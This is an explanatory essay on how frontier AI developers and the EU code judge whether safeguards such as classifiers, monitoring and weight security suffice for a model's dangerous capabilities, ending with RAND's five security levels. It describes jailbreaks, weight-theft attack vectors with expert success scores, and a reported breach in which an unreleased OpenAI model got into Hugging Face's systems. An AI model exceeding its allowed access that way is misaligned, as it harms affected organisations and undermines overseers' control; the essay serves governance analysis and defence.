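# Rating Whether Safeguards Are Adequate for an AI Model's Capabilities

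## Capability thresholds, safeguards and the reviews that compare them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks in which they name the dangerous abilities they watch for and the protections they intend to have in place once a model has them. When a model reaches such an ability, someone at the company has to judge whether the protections are good enough, and this judgment is an adequacy rating. The rating depends on both the safeguards and the model, so unchanged safeguards that were adequate last year can become inadequate when the company uses them for a more capable model. Developers also rate their protections against models that might act on their own against human wishes, which is a separate problem from people misusing or stealing a model.

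### Weights and the two kinds of safeguard

A large AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without the company that made it.

Ordinary users of a closed model send text to the company's servers and get an answer back without ever holding the model file, so the company can put protections in between, called deployment safeguards. Anthropic described four layers of them in plans from October 2024, which it keeps online (Anthropic, 2026). Access controls fit the protections to the user, so that a vetted partner can get looser ones. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognize dangerous content, score the user's request, and the answer as the model writes it. Slower monitoring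 then examines the exchange in more depth. A model that needs little computing power scans everything, and a stronger one examines whatever looks suspicious. The last layer deals with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a user past the protections. Staff patch new ones quickly and retrain the classifiers on them. Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they ban accounts.

All four layers run on the company's systems, not in the weights, so a thief who runs a stolen copy on other hardware faces no classifier or monitoring and has no account the company can close. The trained refusals are in the weights, but the thief can train the model further until they are gone. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its case for protecting weights on the point that whoever obtains them may be able to remove any safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model."

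Weight security means protecting a model's weights from theft or tampering. In 2024, Anthropic planned to allow only temporary access to the weights, and to require a hardware key, a written justification and a colleague's approval each time. It planned to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, and to allow only approved software on staff computers. It also planned to use decoys, including files of fake weights, to detect intruders.

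How strong each kind of safeguard needs to be depends on the threat actor, the kind of attacker it is meant to stop. Someone with an undergraduate degree in biology could plausibly jailbreak a model but is unlikely to break into a data center. Anthropic reasoned this way in May 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its weight security had to withstand. The danger it was concerned about required large numbers of people to have access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any dangerous request, seemed more likely than theft to give them that access. Google DeepMind likewise argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are unlikely to be highly capable thieves. The argument is weaker if a capable thief posts the weights online, because novices can then get an unguarded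 copy without stealing it themselves. Google DeepMind does acknowledge that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging.

### One threshold and the two sides of the comparison

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. Several companies have a threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches it if it can significantly help individuals or groups with, for example, undergraduate science degrees to obtain and use such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar threshold, called "High", for models that give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the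 tools of 2021.

In these definitions, "known" excludes weapons that nobody has made before, for which both companies set a separate, higher threshold. "Help" is relative to a baseline, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found in 2021 stays below OpenAI's threshold, even if its text looks alarming.

To determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, to learn what a determined adversary could get out of the model. Its biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to releasing it, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI runs automated tests first, with scores set in advance that indicate a possible crossing. Expert testing or laboratory studies may follow. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability,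 since people may later find better ways to draw it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written for regulators, adds that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

To assess the safeguards, OpenAI's staff start with the routes by which harm could occur. For each route, they identify safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works and a level of performance it has to reach. Where the risk comes from malicious users, staff can argue that the model will not help such users even under attack, that monitoring will catch them before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access can be trusted. The risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards is the residual risk. If the reviewers find it low enough, they rate the safeguards adequate.

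Suppose a model's results on biological tests show that, without safeguards, it could help a novice build a weapon. Tests of the safeguards might show that classifiers block nearly all such requests, that hired attackers (red-teamers) needed weeks to get around them, and that monitoring detected the attackers early. To rate the safeguards adequate, reviewers must conclude from both findings together that too few novices would get through to raise the risk much. Anthropic's safeguards for this threshold are the ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025 and has promised to maintain or improve. They include classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security controls for the model's weights.

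OpenAI once assessed capabilities and safeguards together by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards on. It dropped the method in 2025 as "flawed", without saying what the flaw was. One obvious flaw is that a model can get a low score by refusing plainly worded test questions, and that score is very little evidence of what the model will do for someone with a good jailbreak.

### The documents in which ratings appear

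In October 2024, Anthropic introduced Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports so that each side of the comparison had its own document. Anthropic's staff compiled them for the company's decision-makers. Full capability testing was required when effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements to a trained model had accumulated. Staff then prepared a Safeguards Report if the results showed that stronger protections were needed. The company sought internal criticism and comments from outside experts, and promised to publish summaries of the reports.

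OpenAI adopted the same pair of documents in April 2025 and acknowledged the parallel. Its staff compile a Safeguards Report for a deployment and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The report matches each route to harm with the safeguards that should block it, gives evidence of how well they work, estimates the residual risk and notes the limits of the information. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. For models above the High threshold, OpenAI publishes a description of the safeguards, which it may shorten or redact. OpenAI can rely on an existing Safeguards Report for a new model if that report already addresses the risk, and it expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or tests.

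Since February 2026, Anthropic has reviewed whether its safeguards are adequate mainly through its Risk Reports. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and certain models in internal use. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Internal specialists draft the report, colleagues look for gaps in the method and evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. At least 200 employees see the full text, other staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version, and the public version must disclose where Anthropic has cut something. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer also receives the report and publishes an opinion on it.

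When Anthropic releases a model between two Risk Reports, it does a separate risk analysis only if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed publicly. So at both companies a rating can be older than the model it covers. That is sensible if the new model differs little from the old one, but the developer again decides whether it does.

The European Union has its own document, the Model Report, which comes from the Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can follow the code to comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may also show compliance by other means, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules underlying the code since August 2, 2026.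 The company writes the Model Report itself and, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), must submit it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models, before placing a model on the market. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies must also carry out the risk assessment behind the report before they significantly update an existing model. The public sees less than the AI Office does. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must publish summaries with high-level accounts of the results and the safeguards.

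OpenAI says it updates a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has materially weakened, for instance after a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, and it can skip an update if the model's abilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is less than a month away.

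Most of these reviews lead up to a release, but OpenAI's framework calls for sufficient safeguards already during development at its "Critical" level, which is above High. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach that level, for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The proposed documentation is based on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration for now and has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework.

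### Who decides

Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. They then promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The company needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarized a stricter earlier process, in which such decisions went to the board and the trust before the company moved forward.

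OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair, appoints its members for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can look into any decision, and the board can reverse it. The group's influence therefore depends a good deal on how awkward it would be for leadership to overrule it.

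Google DeepMind can externally deploy a model that has reached one of its misuse thresholds only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable, but the company's current framework does not identify that function. An earlier version named candidates, including an AGI Safety Council. Google (2026) reports that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, which may or may not be the same body. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. This criticism is fair at least with respect to the framework's failure to name decision-makers.

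### Four claims inside one rating

"Our safeguards are adequate" sounds like one statement. It contains four, and evidence for one of them can leave the others wide open.

A safeguard exists only if the company has built it, not just announced it. Anthropic's October 2024 descriptions of its safeguards were explicitly non-binding plans. Many of the security measures were already in place, but readers could not have relied on the page as a list of existing safeguards.

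A safeguard protects only what it is applied to. A classifier covers only the traffic that passes through it, and a rule about access to the weights covers only the copies that staff apply it to. A safeguard's coverage is the share of the relevant traffic, users or copies that it reaches. Coverage can fall short by accident or by design. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, so it has to rely on vetting those users instead.

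A strong safeguard is hard to defeat where it is running. OpenAI's suggested evidence of strength includes how often red-teamers succeed with a given amount of resources, how common jailbreaks have been in past deployments, and how long the company takes to patch a new one. A red team normally attacks a safeguard that is switched on, so even an excellent result provides no evidence about the places where the safeguard is off.

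Safeguards are adequate when their combined strength and coverage match the capability of the model and the threat actor in question. A classifier that stops a novice who has a few evenings to spend may not stop a funded team with recent PhDs, the kind of adversary Anthropic has in mind for its higher threshold on novel weapons. Testing can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but someone still has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable.

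## What the frameworks mean by "sufficient"

To rate safeguards as adequate, reviewers need a standard for what the safeguards have to achieve. Anthropic, OpenAI and the EU's *Code of Practice* use five kinds of standard between them. Reviewers may check the safeguards against a fixed list of controls, or ask whether they would stop a particular kind of attacker. They may also compare the residual risk with a limit, look for a strong argument that the model does not make catastrophe much more likely, or compare the company with its competitors. Most frameworks mix several of these standards, and the same safeguards can meet one standard and fail another.

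### Five standards

A control list names the measures in advance, and reviewers check that each one is in place. OpenAI has such a list for weight security at its High threshold. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication from managed devices, on-call staff must respond to security alerts around the clock, and outside auditors must check the controls regularly. An auditor can verify these requirements directly. The list also includes a requirement to "embrace Zero Trust principles", which roughly means designing systems so that nobody is trusted just for being inside the company network. It is much harder to judge when a company has fully met that requirement. For deployment safeguards, OpenAI gives only examples and warns against treating them as "a definitive checklist".

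An outcome standard is defined by the attackers that safeguards must withstand and leaves the choice of measures to the company, whereas a company can complete a list of controls without knowing whom they would stop. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the weights of an ASL-3 model had to be "highly protected against non-state attackers", and its deployment safeguards had to hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. ASL-2 security, one level below, only had to stop most opportunistic thieves, and Anthropic expected the level above ASL-3 to stop states. Measure 6.1 of the EU code takes the same approach to security by requiring each company to set a goal that names the threat actors its protections should withstand. The goal must take account of what the company's models can do now and may do later. It must also cover insiders and non-state outside attackers,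 but the company largely decides which other threat actors to include.

A framework can name the attacker without specifying how likely the attack is to succeed. "Highly protected" could mean that a criminal gang with a million dollars has a one in ten chance of stealing the weights, or one in a thousand.

A residual-risk standard ought to settle them, because it limits the risk itself. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Neither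 document gives a maximum acceptable probability, so OpenAI could accept a yearly chance of one in a hundred, or insist on one in a million, and comply with the text either way.

The EU code does not set a number either. Under Commitment 4, a company writes its own criteria for accepting risk. It has to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, explain how it uses them, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons repeats its High threshold almost word for word. Such a tier describes how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, so the regulator cannot learn from it how much danger may remain with them. More usefully, OpenAI's staff must write down why they consider the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, so that someone can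 later check whether those conditions have arisen.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead asks developers at the threshold for known chemical or biological weapons to make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require a strong case that jailbreaks do not work reliably for long, plus precautions against opportunistic theft. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether any increase in risk is significant and whether the evidence is good enough to support that conclusion. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

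A relative standard depends partly on what other companies do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that competitors' models already create whenever it judges a deployment. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor while sharing information to support that claim. Anthropic also has commitments that depend on competitors, and it allows itself to argue that its models add little to the risk others already create.

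### One model under all five

Suppose a company has built a model called Heron that can help novices make known biological weapons. The company encrypts the weights, requires two people to approve any access to them, and has implemented every other control on its list. Hired testers with the budget of a criminal gang spent two months trying to steal the weights and failed. A second team, with the budget of a state and help from an insider, succeeded. Classifiers and monitoring stop 99 percent of the people who try to get weapons help from Heron.

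Suppose also that 2,000 people a year try to make such a weapon. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe unaided and a one-in-10,000 chance with Heron's full help. Without Heron, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.2 percent a year (2,000 × 1/1,000,000). With Heron on the market, 20 people get past the safeguards, which adds roughly another 0.2 percent (20 × 1/10,000), for a total of about 0.4 percent. Real companies have far less precise figures, but the standards lead to different conclusions even with figures like these.

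| Standard | What reviewers find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Every listed control is in place | Pass |
| Outcome against non-state thieves | The gang-sized attack failed | Pass |
| Outcome against states | The state-sized attack succeeded | Fail |
| Residual risk, limit of 1 percent a year | Heron adds 0.2 percent | Pass |
| Residual risk, limit of 0.1 percent a year | Heron adds 0.2 percent | Fail |
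| Strong argument that catastrophe is not significantly likelier | Catastrophe is twice as likely | Fail |
| Comparison with a competitor that stops only half of attempts | Heron's safeguards are far stronger | Pass |

The two residual-risk verdicts rest on the same estimate and differ only because the limits differ. A company that publishes no limit can choose one after seeing the estimate. The strong-argument standard is stricter here than the 1 percent limit because it concerns the change in risk, and a doubling is hard to call insignificant even when the total stays small. Heron could also fail this standard because its evidence is weak, for example if the 99 percent figure came from a test with a dozen volunteers.

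Heron adds almost nothing to the risk when compared with the competitor's model. That model lets 1,000 people through, which adds about 10 percentage points to the yearly risk, and most of the 20 people who get past Heron's safeguards could have used it instead. If the competitor installed good classifiers next month, Heron's contribution would start to matter, even though Heron itself hadn't changed. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its share look small.

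### Anthropic's standard since 2023

Anthropic has used all five kinds. In September 2023 it promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It listed the required controls for each AI Safety Level, or ASL. It also set specific requirements for parts of its testing method, including using 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger level.

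In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its detailed ASL-3 requirements with required outcomes, but kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It wanted to be able to change its safeguards as it learned more, and it had found that new research could make particular testing methods outdated. It also conceded that the science of testing was not mature enough to say exactly how large the buffer should be, which suggests that the sixfold figure had looked more precise than it was.

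Outcome standards also have a weakness, because a company can make them easier to meet by changing which attackers the safeguards must stop. Anthropic had reasonable grounds for removing sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 list of attackers in May 2025, but the change made the standard easier to meet without any improvement to the safeguards.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to work out the details for more dangerous models later, and to describe the safeguards required at each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. It wrote that the safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning, and that it would like the whole industry to adopt them.

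In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of the policy, which no longer promises that the company will meet the hardest requirements on its own. The new version has two columns. One lists the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do. The other lists "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which use the strong-argument standard and which Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps this arrangement.

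How much Anthropic's plans differ from its recommendations depends on the threshold. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons, it recommends that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It could do both and still have a model that a well-funded team can jailbreak.

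The gap is wider still for models that dramatically speed up research, including AI research itself. Here Anthropic recommends a strong argument that not even teams backed by the most capable states would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that malicious insiders, including the company's own chief executive, would get no significant help either. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research projects, complete logs of critical AI development work, and an internal red team that finds more jailbreaks than its paid outside testers do. These projects are worthwhile and people can check their results, but finishing them would not show that the weights are safe from theft by a state.

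*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had determined that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected progress as well as observed progress. By Anthropic's own account, the policy's strictest recommendations now apply to it, but it has not promised to follow them unilaterally.

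Anthropic's new policy requires its Risk Reports to give the remaining risk for each threat, state whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendation, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Under the old policy, a model with unacceptable risk was not supposed to go ahead. Anthropic can now report that it falls short of its own recommendation and argue that the benefits justify going ahead anyway.

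### OpenAI's standard and its first Critical model

OpenAI has kept the form of a binding rule, under which safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk. When it announced its April 2025 framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it had set "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means in practice.

Those requirements are mostly about method. The framework doesn't specify how well safeguards have to perform, because staff decide that case by case. OpenAI also requires only one argument for each route by which a malicious user could do harm. That argument can concern the model's resistance, the monitoring or the users' trustworthiness. Staff can rely on all three, but if they rely on only one and are wrong about it, nothing else covers that route.

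The framework's wording is strictest at the Critical level, where OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity, making it the first model to reach this point. By then the company was also dealing with a breach in which another of its unreleased models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. Axios'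 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same post, that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The September 1 post specified an outcome: the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or to attack well-defended targets from start to finish. Whether OpenAI complied with the rule about halting development depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI had continued some training in August, before it published any standard for the Critical level, but it had not yet formally placed Astra at that level.

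The evidence for "sufficiently" has a similar problem, because OpenAI published no pass mark for its tests. When tested with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. That is a large improvement, and classifiers, monitoring and limits on access add further protection. But a reader cannot tell whether a score of 85 percent would have delayed the release, or whether any score would have.

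### The dispute over flexible standards

Both companies have a good case against fixed lists. Anthropic found that specifying controls for future, more capable models was "overly rigid", and prefers to state which attackers a developer's argument must address. No one writing a list in 2023 could have anticipated every attack that models or people could carry out in 2026, and a company that must follow that list may spend money on controls that no longer matter.

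A list can also name a control without specifying how strong it must be. OpenAI's April 2025 controls for High models already included workload isolation and network segmentation, which keep one compromised program from reaching everything else. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI required stronger isolation for programs that run untrusted code, and new network controls so that a single compromised workload could not by itself get unauthorized access to the internet.

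Anthropic gives a different reason for not binding itself alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Keeping a promise to stop could therefore leave the world less safe, and the promise would be worth little if everyone expected the company to break it. Anthropic presents this as preparation for a situation that had not yet arisen when it wrote the policy.

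Recent events make this argument less convincing than it was in February. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's training and release on its own. Then, in November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). These cases show that a leading company can stop on its own, at least for a while. Defenders of the flexible policy can fairly reply that Anthropic paused without an unconditional promise to do so, and that its policy had said it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment applied. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it likes, whereas a promise with a stated condition gives outsiders something to hold it to. Anthropic's chief executive seems to see the value of such constraints. In *We Must Pace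 the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

The main objection to flexible standards concerns their level of assurance, or how sure a company must be that its safeguards work. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new framework more sensibly structured than the old one, with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. On security, he wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it does and does not plan to withstand, as Anthropic did. He also suggested that OpenAI report results, such as competent red-teamers trying a particular attack and failing.

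A company can fail a standard like this in clear cases, so the objection goes a little too far if it means that nobody can fail. A company's reviewers could hardly find the risk sufficiently minimized if its classifiers were switched off, and OpenAI did delay Astra while it strengthened the safeguards. But the objection is right about close cases, where a standard is most needed. When a result is neither plainly good nor plainly bad, the company can call it sufficient and no outsider can prove otherwise. Anthropic's "strong argument" standard is open to the same criticism, since the policy does not define how strong the argument must be.

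Much of this could be fixed without going back to lists. OpenAI's staff already have to choose a performance level for each safeguard, so the company could publish those levels before it tests, leaving out details that would help attackers, and still be free to replace any safeguard with a better one. One of Anthropic's requirements partly works this way. The company promises that its classifiers will remain at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to block weapons requests. Testers could compare new classifiers with the old ones and find that the company had broken its promise. But the requirement doesn't account for the current model's abilities, so classifiers could keep meeting it even as the models became too dangerous for that level of protection.

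## RAND's five security levels

A requirement to protect weights against "non-state attackers" means little unless companies and regulators agree on what such attackers can do. A 2024 report for the US nonprofit research organization RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues), offers a common description. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system meets a level if it would probably stop attackers of the matching class.

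The scale covers only the theft or copying of weights. Nevo and colleagues left out tampering with a model and misuse through its normal interface, so a company could reach SL5 with a model that any user can jailbreak.

### How RAND built the scale

Nevo and colleagues started with the attackers. They describe each class by the largest operation it can mount.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
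|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
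| OC5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Besides having more money and staff, OC4 and OC5 operations have legal cover and can intercept communications. OC5 operations also draw on access that a state has built up over decades. Each class describes an operation rather than a state, so the same state can run both kinds. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

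OC3 covers two very different kinds of attacker, criminal syndicates and insiders. An insider, such as a senior researcher, has much less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues group the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

The RAND researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights. These include exploiting outdated software, tricking employees, bribery, tampering with suppliers' equipment and military takeover. For most of them, the researchers found documented cases of the method being used against a real system. They accepted a few others on expert testimony, either because most of the experts who commented expected the attack to emerge or because several said it had already happened in secret.

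To work out which attackers could do what, they consulted 32 experts, including national security officials, security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. The experts estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each attack. The authors showed them draft estimates, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, so that 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. These are the scores for six of the attacks:

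| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Using an extra, less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing someone | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading signals that leak from hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

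For most attacks, the scores are for an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, and an attack counts as successful even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. A 5 for tricking employees therefore doesn't mean that a syndicate has an 80 percent chance of stealing a well-guarded model.

Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so the authors estimated where opinion centered rather than calculating an average. The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and about attackers up to OC3, but disagreed much more about states, and about physical break-ins, supply chains and human spying. On attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers, they agreed mainly that the uncertainty was large. The authors also suspect that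 the table understates the threat, because the most advanced state operations rarely become public. The number of attacks that only states can carry out is given as eight in the main text and about a dozen in the summary, while the table has nine such rows.

Nevo and colleagues used the scores to help decide which defenses belong at which level. A defense goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so measures against it start at SL3. Reading leaked signals first scores above 1 for OC4, and the SL4 list includes protection against the simplest of these attacks. They then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add backup defenses in case others fail. The cutoff leaves some risk at every level, since an attack with a 15 percent chance of success still scores 1.

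### The five levels

For each level, Nevo and colleagues give a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures they estimate a system needs. The lists are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

SL1 should stop amateurs. Employees log in with a password and a second factor, have only the access they need for their work, and leave a record when they use sensitive systems. A company gets much of this by using modern cloud services. SL2 should stop most professionals who are looking for easy targets. The company keeps its weights on servers, never on laptops, tracks copies across its network, and brings in outsiders to review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders, although "Securing AI Model Weights" describes them as one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

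SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Authorized staff can work with the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, gives the team access to designs and code, and has it act as a malicious employee. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that breaching one is not enough.

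At SL4, which should stop most standard state operations, the company can no longer rely on software for its most critical protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The company also uses confidential computing, which protects data inside the processor while programs use it. It vets its investors and has four independent layers of security.

SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when they are in use for customers. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. It also matches the protection the US government requires for its most closely held secrets and has eight independent layers of security. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. They thought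 some of the necessary measures might take around five years to develop, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

RAND's definitions become more cautious at higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, and an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations. For SL5, someone only has to be able to claim plausibly that the system would stop most top-priority state operations. RAND doesn't attach a percentage to any of these phrases.

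The experts also agreed less about the higher levels. They largely accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, and others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

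### Two meanings of "SL3"

RAND defines the levels by outcome, so a company is at SL3 if a criminal syndicate or a malicious insider would probably fail to steal the weights. RAND also provides benchmarks, which list security measures to help companies reach each level. Saying a company is "at SL3" can also mean that it has installed all the measures in the benchmarks up to SL3.

Suppose a company called Alder has every measure in the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks and every SL3 measure except the restricted interface. It requires two people to approve sensitive actions, has a program for detecting insider threats and pays an elite team to attack its systems. But forty researchers can open the weight file directly on a monitored research server, because the interface would slow down their experiments.

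Alder is at SL2 by the checklist, since SL3 requires the full list. It probably falls short of SL3 by outcome too. Any of the forty could copy the file, and the monitoring might not reveal this until the copy was gone. A gang that took over one researcher's account could avoid many of Alder's other defenses.

Now suppose Alder installs the interface but removes its honeypots, the decoy systems that expose intruders. Alder is still at SL2 by the checklist. But the weights would be nearly as hard for a syndicate or an insider to steal as if the honeypots were there, so Alder may well have reached SL3 as RAND defines it. Nevo and colleagues expect some organizations to achieve the same goals by slightly different means.

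The opposite error is more dangerous. Alder could install everything on the list and forget an old copy of the weights on a test server. Nevo and colleagues use the same kind of case to argue that otherwise comprehensive security does not help if a less secure copy exists. SL2 already requires Alder to keep track of copies, so in this case Alder has not really completed the list. But an assessor could not confirm that Alder meets this requirement just by checking that it has a policy and a tracking tool. The assessor would have to know that no stray copy exists, which means checking an outcome.

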